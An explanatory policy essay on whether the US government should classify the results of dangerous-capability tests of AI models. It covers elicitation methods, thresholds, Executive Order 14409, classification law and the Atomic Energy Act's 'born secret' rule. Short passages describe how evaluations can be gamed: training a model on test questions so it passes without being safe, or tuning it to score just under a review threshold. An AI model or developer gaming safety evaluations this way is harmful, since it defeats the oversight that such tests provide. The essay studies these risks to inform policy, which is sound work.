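# Government classification of dangerous AI capability findings

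## What a dangerous-capability finding contains and who holds it

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and a few governments now run their own tests. Testers check, for example, whether a model can break into a protected computer network or help someone build a biological weapon. A capability finding is the result of such a test together with the evidence for it. A result that a model cannot do something is also a finding.

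Some findings would help the people the testers worry about. Governments have long kept secret what they know about weapons and codes, and they could do the same with these findings. Whether to do so became a practical question in the United States in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a classified process of testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The government could classify only its own test results. It could treat every such finding like the design of nuclear weapons, which is secret no matter who works it out. It could forbid particular companies to disclose particular findings, as it already does with some patent applicants. Or it could allow findings to be published, either whole or with the riskiest passages removed. People arguing over these options can easily have different parts of a finding in mind, so it helps to lay out those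 parts first.

### How testers arrive at a finding

The work starts with a threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, notes that developers often define thresholds through something measurable, such as a test score. Its example is a model that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. A threshold can also be set earlier. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls for markers for the component skills that come before a dangerous one.

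Next the testers try to bring the capability out. A model rarely shows all it can do at the first request, so they vary the prompts, give it software tools and sometimes train it further. These prompts, tools and training make up the elicitation method, which can strongly affect the results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) note in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or only that the testers missed an effective method, which makes negative findings harder to trust than positive ones.

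The testers then compare the score with the threshold. Depending on the result, a developer's managers might pause training, hold back the release, restrict who may use the model or tighten its security. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The score alone is not enough for either decision, because a person still has to judge how far success in a test carries over to a real target.

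In a hypothetical case, Developer A, an American company, has an unreleased model. Under the cyber threshold in its safety policy, A will not release a model without new safeguards if the model, working alone, takes control of a simulated company network in at least 10 of 50 attempts. The model succeeds twice with plain prompts. A's testers then spend three weeks building tools for it and training it on records of past intrusions, after which it succeeds 19 times. In one of those runs, it gets in through a previously unknown flaw in software that thousands of real companies use. A postpones the release and tells the government.

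### The six parts

A's finding has six parts, whose value varies by reader. A or the government could release any one of them while withholding others. The first part is the fact that the model crossed the threshold. The second is its score, 19 out of 50, and the third is the threshold itself, 10 out of 50. The fourth is the elicitation method, which was three weeks of tool-building and training. The fifth is the dangerous output, which here is working exploit code that uses the unknown flaw and in a biological test might be a weapon design. The sixth is the test questions, which are the simulated network and the tasks A set in it.

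| Part | To an attacker | To a rival developer | To a regulator | To a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | Word that the attack is possible | Word that A may be ahead | A reason to look closer or act | A warning without its grounds |
| Score | A hint of how reliable such a tool would be | A measure of the gap | The margin by which A's model crossed | A way to compare models, if others take the same test |
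| Elicitation method | A recipe for similar models | The same recipe, and a check on its own testing | The means to judge whether the score is sound | Little directly, but outside experts could check the claim |
| Dangerous output | A weapon ready for use | Little, unless its own systems have the flaw | Proof, and a flaw to get repaired | Little beyond the danger, until a repair exists |
| Test questions | Practice material for a model | Practice material, and a way to pass without being safe | The means to repeat the test | Little directly |
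| Threshold | Very little | A standard to adopt or dispute | A line to enforce | A promise to hold A to |

The dangerous output is the part of a finding whose handling is easiest to decide. If it is an exploit for an unrepaired software flaw, publishing it would let anyone able to run it attack the software, but the software's maker must still be told about the flaw to repair it. Most of the reason for secrecy ends once users have installed the repair, whereas a weapon design stays dangerous to publish.

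The interests in secrecy and outside checking conflict over the elicitation method. Shevlane and colleagues advise caution in sharing such techniques, especially when they took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, as A's did over three weeks. An attacker with a similar model could use the method to skip that work. But an outside checker also needs the method more than anything else in the finding, because without it nobody can tell whether the model could do no better than 19 out of 50 or the testers stopped too early. The specially trained copy of the model is even more dangerous than the method, but it is an object to guard rather than part of the finding.

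Test questions need protection for two reasons. Someone could train a model on them to make it more dangerous, or train a model on them just to pass, which would make a good result meaningless. Shevlane and colleagues compare the second problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that testers keep some questions private. Song and colleagues also want test materials kept secure so that developers cannot game them. The risk of gaming applies even to tests with harmless questions, and preventing it requires no more secrecy than an examination board uses.

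The score matters most to competitors. Results on dangerous tasks tend to track a model's general ability, so a rival that sees A's 19 out of 50 may conclude that it is falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues raise this worry and sketch a possible policy in which developers tell each other when a model has passed certain thresholds, set high so as to reveal little, but withhold further detail, including the score, until deployment.

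There is a fair case for being open about the threshold itself. Song and colleagues give carefully defined thresholds as an example of something developers may find it in their own interest to share, even with competitors. Keeping the threshold secret also makes the rest of the finding less useful, because "crossed" means little to a reader who does not know what the model crossed, and developers do not all set the same threshold. The American government has been less open about its own arrangements. It finished its voluntary testing framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

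The remaining part is the bare fact that something is possible. It looks the most harmless, but people disagree about it most, since some hold that knowing a thing is possible is already half the secret. A recent episode gives some idea of how that knowledge affects everyone else. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster. It also told them to remove several methods, some of them common on the web, without saying that anyone had broken them. An official would not name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges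 Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

Eight large technology companies backed the announcement's call to upgrade. One was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, whose chief executive said he had been briefed: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Readers without a briefing had more trouble interpreting the announcement. Anthropic had published theoretical findings about a different family of encryption only days before, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant those; the Journal's official said they did not. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.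 The parallel is loose, because the discoveries resemble A's exploit more than a test score. Still, announcing the discoveries without details seems to have worked best for people who could ask for those details.

### Three kinds of holder

Under American law, who made a finding matters as much as what it contains. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 Obama order that governs ordinary classification, applies to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls.

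A company's finding about its own model normally falls outside that description. That includes A's result of 19 out of 50, as well as findings by researchers or auditors whom A chooses to give access. A may publish a finding, keep it private, or tell some people more than others, within the limits of its contracts and any law that requires it to report. When A tells the government, the government receives a copy of the finding but does not become the author of A's test.

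A government tester's finding is the government's from the start, if its staff did the work on a model they could obtain for themselves. Several bodies do such testing:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations; during 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name on its page at NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
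- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and it now assesses the cyber abilities of AI models.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested what commercial models know about building them.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body, and American classification rules do not govern what it finds for itself.

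CAISI needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it has assessed. The NSA's assessments do not depend on a developer's cooperation either. Companies cannot opt out of them and might not be told the results (Breaking Defense, 2026), so a company can be the subject of a finding it has never read.

A government test of a model that only the company can supply is a mixed case. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The government produces the result and can classify it, but the result contains the company's trade secrets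 throughout, and the company supplied the model on conditions. Because the scheme is voluntary, the company can also refuse access next time. The list of participants may also stay private. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

Developer A can fall into two of these categories at once. Suppose the NSA borrows A's model, repeats the test and gets 21 out of 50. The NSA's result is government information and A's score of 19 is not, although an attacker would learn much the same from either.

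### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

An authorised official classifies information by marking it Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official can mark a document passage by passage, so the six parts of a finding can have different levels. For example, the NSA might mark the exploit Top Secret and leave the threshold unmarked.

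A reader must then meet two conditions. The first is clearance, the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. A company needs its own clearance before it can hold such material. The second is need-to-know, which means that the reader must require this particular item for official work. An analyst of foreign submarines with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not entitled to see the NSA's test of A's model, nor is a regulator who needs the result for his job but has no clearance.

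Commercial confidentiality is much looser than classification. A protects its finding through employment contracts, nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law. It chooses whom to tell and can later decide to publish. If an employee discloses the finding, A will usually sue, although stealing trade secrets is also a crime. By contrast, only the government can declassify classified information, and disclosing it without authorisation can lead to prison. A "controlled" marking falls between the two, limiting how agencies handle sensitive material without requiring readers to hold a clearance. Pistillo and Stix suggest that government AI institutes use either this marking or full classification for what developers tell them before release. Unclassified findings are therefore not always public, since CAISI can run an unclassified test of A's model and still be obliged to A to keep the result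 confidential.

The rules also apply to A. If the NSA classifies its result of 21 out of 50, the engineers who built the model and designed the original test cannot read the report without a clearance, even though they could probably guess most of its contents.

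## The case for classifying the government's own test results

The Trump administration has chosen the form of secrecy that binds the fewest people. The classified testing under Executive Order 14409 leaves companies free to decide what to do with their own test results. The approach needs no new statute, because presidents already regulate the government's secrets by executive order. The argument is that if officials may classify how well the government's missiles fly, they may also classify how well a borrowed AI model breaks into networks.

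### The legal test for classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules, and it was still in force in mid-2026. On 9 July the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, signed a notice on how agencies should carry out reviews under the order, according to ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026). No new order appears to have replaced it by early December.

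Under the 2009 order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", the power to make something secret in the first place, which the President, the Vice President and certain agency heads hold and can delegate in writing.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to a listed category. The list includes weapons systems, intelligence methods and codes, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
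- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Most dangerous-capability findings would easily fit one of the order's categories. A cyber result would come under the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and a result on designing pathogens could come under weapons of mass destruction. The requirement to describe the damage that disclosure could cause is harder to meet. An official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified, although the order gives nobody the right to enforce this rule in court.

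The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that does not need protection. An agency therefore could not lawfully classify a test to hide its staff's mistakes, or to spare embarrassment to a developer the White House liked. But all these bans depend on motive, which is hard to prove when the document is secret. The order also does not prohibit an agency from classifying a report for good reasons when doing so happens to help one company against another.

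The official must also set a date or an event for release. If no earlier date is possible, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. Ten years is a very long time in AI, so the option of naming an event matters more here than it might elsewhere. The NSA could mark Developer A's exploit for release once the software's users had installed the repair.

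People who already have access to a classified document can challenge its status and appeal to a panel of senior officials from six parts of the government. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* describes this panel as the last resort for deciding whether information still needs protection. An outsider can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the same panel, but has to argue without having seen the document. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for classified records. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that it covers only records that are "in fact properly classified", so a breach of the 2009 order could in principle defeat it.

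### Applying the test to Developer A

The NSA's result of 21 out of 50 meets the ownership condition, but it is less clear whether disclosing it would do damage. A already has its own score of 19 and may publish it, so an official would have to explain what further harm would come from releasing the NSA's score. One possible answer is that the NSA got more out of the model than A did, and the gap between the scores shows how good the agency's elicitation method is. Another relies on the 2009 order, which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new that meets the usual conditions. A table ranking every American model by its skill at attacking networks might qualify even if no single score did.

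Suppose the NSA also tests A's model on a copy of a military network, and the model finds four flaws. Classifying the list of flaws is much easier to justify, because an enemy could obviously use the list to attack the real network.

A's own score of 19 does not meet the ownership condition, however dangerous the result. If A gives the NSA a copy, the agency could perhaps mark that copy as classified, because it controls it, but the marking would not apply to A's original.

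Contracts are the main exception. If the NSA pays A to run a test, A produces the result for the government, and an official can classify it. The order also requires contractors, licensees and grantees who produce information they believe should be classified to protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Some AI developers sell services to the Defense Department, but a contract to supply a chatbot does not appear to bring safety tests that the company runs for itself under this rule, because the order defines "information" by the same criteria of ownership, production and control.

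Findings from abroad are easier to classify. If UK AISI shares a finding with the US government in confidence, the finding counts as foreign government information, and officials presume that disclosing it without authorisation would damage national security.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's published text gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to build two things.

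The first was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Although the process is classified, officials would still have to decide whether each result meets the conditions for classification in the 2009 order. Before designating a model, the NSA Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the AI executive order does not define a covered frontier model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote in a post that the framework should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not each new version of an existing model, as quoted in Federal News Network's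 *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would count as covered. If so, the developer could offer the government the 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model next. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could fit a 30-day review alongside their other preparations and release on time.

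Under the order, the government is to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline and no standard for what is appropriate, and it creates no right that A could enforce in court, so A may never learn of the NSA's 21 out of 50. Still, the provision implies that the government will share some results, and with researchers as well as developers. Sharing a classified result would require either giving the recipients security clearances or writing an unclassified summary.

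Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway.

An earlier part of the order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry volunteers to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair. If the clearinghouse works, the government can keep an exploit secret and still get the flaw fixed, which removes one of the better objections to classifying dangerous outputs.

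### From June to December 2026

On 5 June the President issued a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is addressed to the Secretaries of War and Energy and the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI. The memorandum is mainly about using AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. It also directs the defence, energy and intelligence leadership, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to help companies protect their data centres and technology. That help could include joint testing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that it rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same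 subject.

That month, the President also made the NSA Director national manager for the security of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The Director therefore decides whether a model is dangerous and is also responsible for the networks it might attack.

About a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order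 gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so the pause may partly reflect a dispute over responsibilities as well as security concerns.

The pause was not complete. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart jointly released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed a Chinese model. It included scores on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The government might classify cyber findings of this kind, but these concerned a foreign competitor and are weak evidence of how freely CAISI could publish on an American model. In October the data company Scale AI released a chemistry test that it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had run about 30 models on the test's 600 questions and that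 the best answered about 67% correctly.

These were exceptions. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article published in La Nación in November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

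Meanwhile the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but the White House withheld it. Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework document is not, a distinction that later coverage often missed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote that it was also unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

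Policy changed again in the autumn, but mostly outside the testing scheme. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Five days later the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors may learn a good deal about the companies' own tests, but nothing announced so far gives them access to the NSA's tests.

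### What secrecy could protect

The White House has offered little public defence of classifying the government's test results, and it did not answer CBS's repeated questions. This section therefore draws the case for classification from the orders, press accounts and what is known about the tests.

The best evidence concerns Mythos, the Anthropic model whose arrival in April prompted the June order. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that the model found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and browsers and that the company withheld it from general release. Intelligence agencies then tried it on the government's own systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads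 both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed American official later gave the Associated Press a more careful version, which NDTV carried. The official said that Anthropic had teamed up with the agencies for the exercise and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

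Warner described a break-in, while the official described finding vulnerabilities, which might be the first step of one. An attacker would still need a working exploit and often a way past other defences. On either account, though, the full result would include a list of weak points in the country's most protected networks, and an attacker who obtained it could skip the work that required Mythos. It is hard to think of a finding that better meets the conditions of the 2009 order, because the information belongs to a listed category, the damage from disclosure is easy to describe, and the need for secrecy lasts at least until the agencies have repaired the flaws.

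The exercise gives weaker support for keeping Mythos's general capabilities secret. Anthropic had already published a long description of them, and officials could release their own assessment without naming any government system.

Test results can also have offensive value. If the NSA knows that A's model gets into a certain kind of network in 21 of 50 attempts, Cyber Command has some idea of what it could do to a similar network abroad. The same result would be useful to the people defending that network. Semafor argues in the administration's favour that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on coming capabilities, an advantage a government would want to keep private anyway. The June memorandum strengthens this argument because the agencies it addresses are supposed to use these models. But an agency that hopes to use a capability may be slower to warn everyone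 else about it.

Stopping developers from gaming the tests is a weaker reason to classify the results, because testers can withhold only the questions. FedScoop reported that Scale AI held back its chemistry questions and still published results.

A similar argument could be made for keeping the government's threshold secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold might tune a model to score just below it and avoid review. This risk seems small in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part.

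Semafor argues more broadly that the government has little to hide yet. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe, and says most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector. CAISI's small budget supports this. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Mythos exercise is evidence against Semafor's view, at least for cyber tests, where the intelligence agencies have both the expertise and the targets. If Semafor is right about other areas, officials also have less to classify there. They cannot describe the damage from disclosing knowledge they do not have, and they are not allowed to use classification to conceal that a testing programme is thin.

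### The trouble with checking a secret process

Semafor also raises the plainest objection, that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret, and that doing so with AI does not inspire confidence. The comparison is weaker for elicitation methods, because publishing one might well help someone attack a network, whereas publishing a crash test does not help anyone crash a car. It works better for the threshold and the final verdict, since citizens can learn quite a lot from them without attackers learning much.

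A secret process is most worrying when it finds no danger. Suppose the NSA had stopped after plain prompts, recorded two successes in 50 and decided that A's model was not covered. The model would be released to the public, and no outside expert could notice that the testers had stopped three weeks too early. A false alarm is at least likely to bring a complaint from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that such matters should rest on verifiable evidence and not on "institutional faith". Cleared reviewers from outside the NSA could supply some of that evidence without publishing anything, and the June order's reference to researchers leaves room for them. It is not publicly known whether the agencies have invited any.

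In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects the government to take more control over AI whatever its critics think. He worries that classification reinforces itself. Once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide what to do, and outsiders cannot test that claim because the evidence is classified. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI and independent evaluators to keep enough expertise to disagree.

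How much this matters depends on how the government uses the secret verdicts. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise called the order a de facto preapproval regime in June. A Commerce Department directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, in late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. These episodes came before the framework was finished, so they do not show how it works now, but they suggest that an unfavourable result could delay a product. The company would then want to see the evidence, and its competitors would want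 to know that officials treated everyone alike.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download. The large companies that saw the draft can prepare for rules that smaller ones have to guess at. The ban on classifying information to restrain competition would not help the smaller companies, even with proof of a bad motive, because the framework is not classified. The White House has just not published it. For the same reason, no official has had to describe the damage its release would do or set a date when the secrecy ends. CAISI's missing reports seem to be in the same position, since the press accounts describe an instruction to stop publishing, not a decision to classify. The government has good reason to classify a list of flaws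 in secret networks, but that does not justify withholding the framework or CAISI's unclassified reports.

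## The case for treating findings like nuclear restricted data

When the NSA classifies its result of 21 out of 50, Developer A can still publish its own score of 19. Anyone who thinks the score is dangerous will want a rule that binds Developer A too. American law has such a rule for one subject, nuclear energy, where information can be secret even if a private person worked it out alone. The rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) describes the Act's controls as going beyond any that Congress imposed before or afterwards.

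Some people who cite the Act in arguments about AI hold that it already covers certain findings, because a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be giving out nuclear secrets. Others want Congress to pass a similar law for dangerous AI knowledge in general. The claim about existing law is fairly strong within narrow limits, but it is hard to define what a new law would cover.

### How the Act works

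The Act's definition of restricted data, which the Energy Department reproduces in DOE's *Restricted Data*, has three parts. It covers all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Restricted data is secret from the start, regardless of who produced it, who owns it or whether anyone has marked it, which is why people call it "born secret". It stays secret until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category, whereas ordinary information is open unless an official acts to classify it.

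The Energy Department now runs this system under its own regulations, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules. Under eCFR's *Introduction*, new information within the definition is presumed restricted until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires the director to weigh, among other factors, how widely known the information already is, whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist to build a weapon, and how much the public would gain from its publication. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify the information. The regulations repeat the 2009 order's bans on classifying for improper reasons and add a ban on withholding information that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety.

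As an extra safeguard, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. This safeguard is in tension with the idea that information is born secret. The regulations apply to anyone who generates information that might be restricted, and the criminal provisions do not mention a written decision. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home could therefore risk prosecution by posting it online before the Secretary had made a decision.

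The penalties depend heavily on what the person intended:

- Under U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe that someone would use the data that way.
- Acquiring restricted data with the same intent also carries up to life in prison. U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* has no lesser version of this offence for people who merely had reason to believe that harm would follow.
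- Present and former government employees, contractors and nuclear licensees commit an offence if they knowingly pass restricted data to someone they have reason to believe is not authorised to receive it. Prosecutors do not have to show any intent to injure the country, but the maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500.

The offence for contractors could matter a good deal to AI companies. It applies to contractors of any federal agency and to their employees, and the text does not require the data to come from the contract. A developer that sells a chatbot to the Defense Department therefore seems to be covered, even if the nuclear information came from a test the company ran for itself.

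The government can also act before anyone publishes, which protects a secret much better than prosecuting someone afterwards. The Act's provision on injunctions, included in the U.S. Code's *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty*, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" violate the Act. The government did this in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

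Information leaves the category only when officials release it. U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* directs them to review restricted data continuously and to declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments decide together, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called "formerly restricted data". The name is misleading because the public has no more access to one category than to the other, as FAS's *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* points out.

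Restricted data has no equivalent of the 2009 order's ten-year default. The Energy Department's regulations prohibit automatic declassification, and eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* requires the department to review its classification guides only once every five years. A leak does not end the secrecy, although a credible one can prompt a review. People with access to restricted data must not confirm whether something in the open literature is accurate. Anyone may propose declassification, but only people who already have access have the formal right to challenge a decision.

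### Nuclear findings under the present law

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, makes the fullest argument that the Act already applies to AI. They start from the fact that nuclear information can be restricted whatever its source. A model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb may therefore be restricted data even if the model assembled them entirely from public sources. The government took the same position on the magazine article in 1979, arguing that the danger lay in putting certain concepts together for the first time.

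Zhang and Henderson's human example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. According to them, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips called himself a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could. Zhang and Henderson infer that the Act becomes more relevant as models approach the ability of such a student. By late 2026 the best models were well past undergraduate physics in many respects, so by this argument the question already matters in practice. However, a correct paper design takes more than general ability, and a model's answer may be fluent but wrong.

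Zhang and Henderson then distinguish between keeping a model on a company's own computers and releasing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can filter what it tells users, so perhaps only an answer containing nuclear secrets would be restricted data, and not the model itself. Filters are of little use once a developer releases the weights, because anyone can download them and remove the protection. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from those weights, the weights might be restricted data from the moment training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information might count, but separating them from the rest would be very hard, so a court would more likely have to treat the file as a whole. The developer also could not recall copies that people had already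 downloaded.

Intent is the weaker part of the argument. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings could be used against it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was substantially closer to the point where its models might pose real nuclear and other risks, which makes it harder for the company to claim it did not know of them. But the statute requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the specific data to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. A general warning that future models might be dangerous falls short of that, and a company that filters its model's answers can cite the filter as evidence that it tried to prevent such use. The argument is stronger against a developer that tests its model, sees it produce a workable design and releases the weights anyway.

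In that situation the finding itself gives the developer "reason to believe," so a developer that tests for nuclear knowledge may be in a worse legal position than one that never looks. Zhang and Henderson propose that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models. They add that informal conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same level later. Formal guidance would be more useful if it also protected developers that test in good faith and report what they find.

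Suppose A runs such a test by asking its model 50 questions about weapon design, and the model answers all of them in detail. The answers might be restricted data, and so might any question that itself reveals a secret. It is hard to see the fact that the model crossed a threshold as data about weapon design, because that fact describes the model. An overall score probably falls outside the definition for the same reason. A list of which answers were right is different, because it would confirm which designs work. But A's staff could not compile that list reliably, because they don't have the secret information needed to check the answers.

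The government has the secret knowledge needed to test AI models for nuclear risks, which explains much about how that testing has developed. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and the results remain undisclosed. In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the agency, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. This arrangement lets people without clearances benefit from secret knowledge, because the company gets a working safeguard without having to publish the answers that would justify it. Outsiders cannot check how dangerous the models were, though releasing an overall verdict probably would not reveal a weapon design.

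The Act covers few other findings. It clearly does not cover a model's skill at designing a pathogen or A's result on the simulated company network. Cyber testing overlaps with it slightly, because the Energy Department presumes that vulnerabilities of American nuclear weapons to sabotage are restricted data. If a model found a way to interfere with a warhead, the result would probably be restricted data from the moment it was discovered, but a flaw in the office software of a civilian power station probably would not be.

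Zhang and Henderson end by suggesting that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may make more sense to focus on what people do with the information than on the information itself.

### A similar law for AI

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) make the most developed case for extending the nuclear approach, though they write about AI research, such as new training methods, rather than test results. They present the policy as one of two legally workable examples, the other being a system of government approval for training and releasing models, and they do not specifically endorse prioritizing it.

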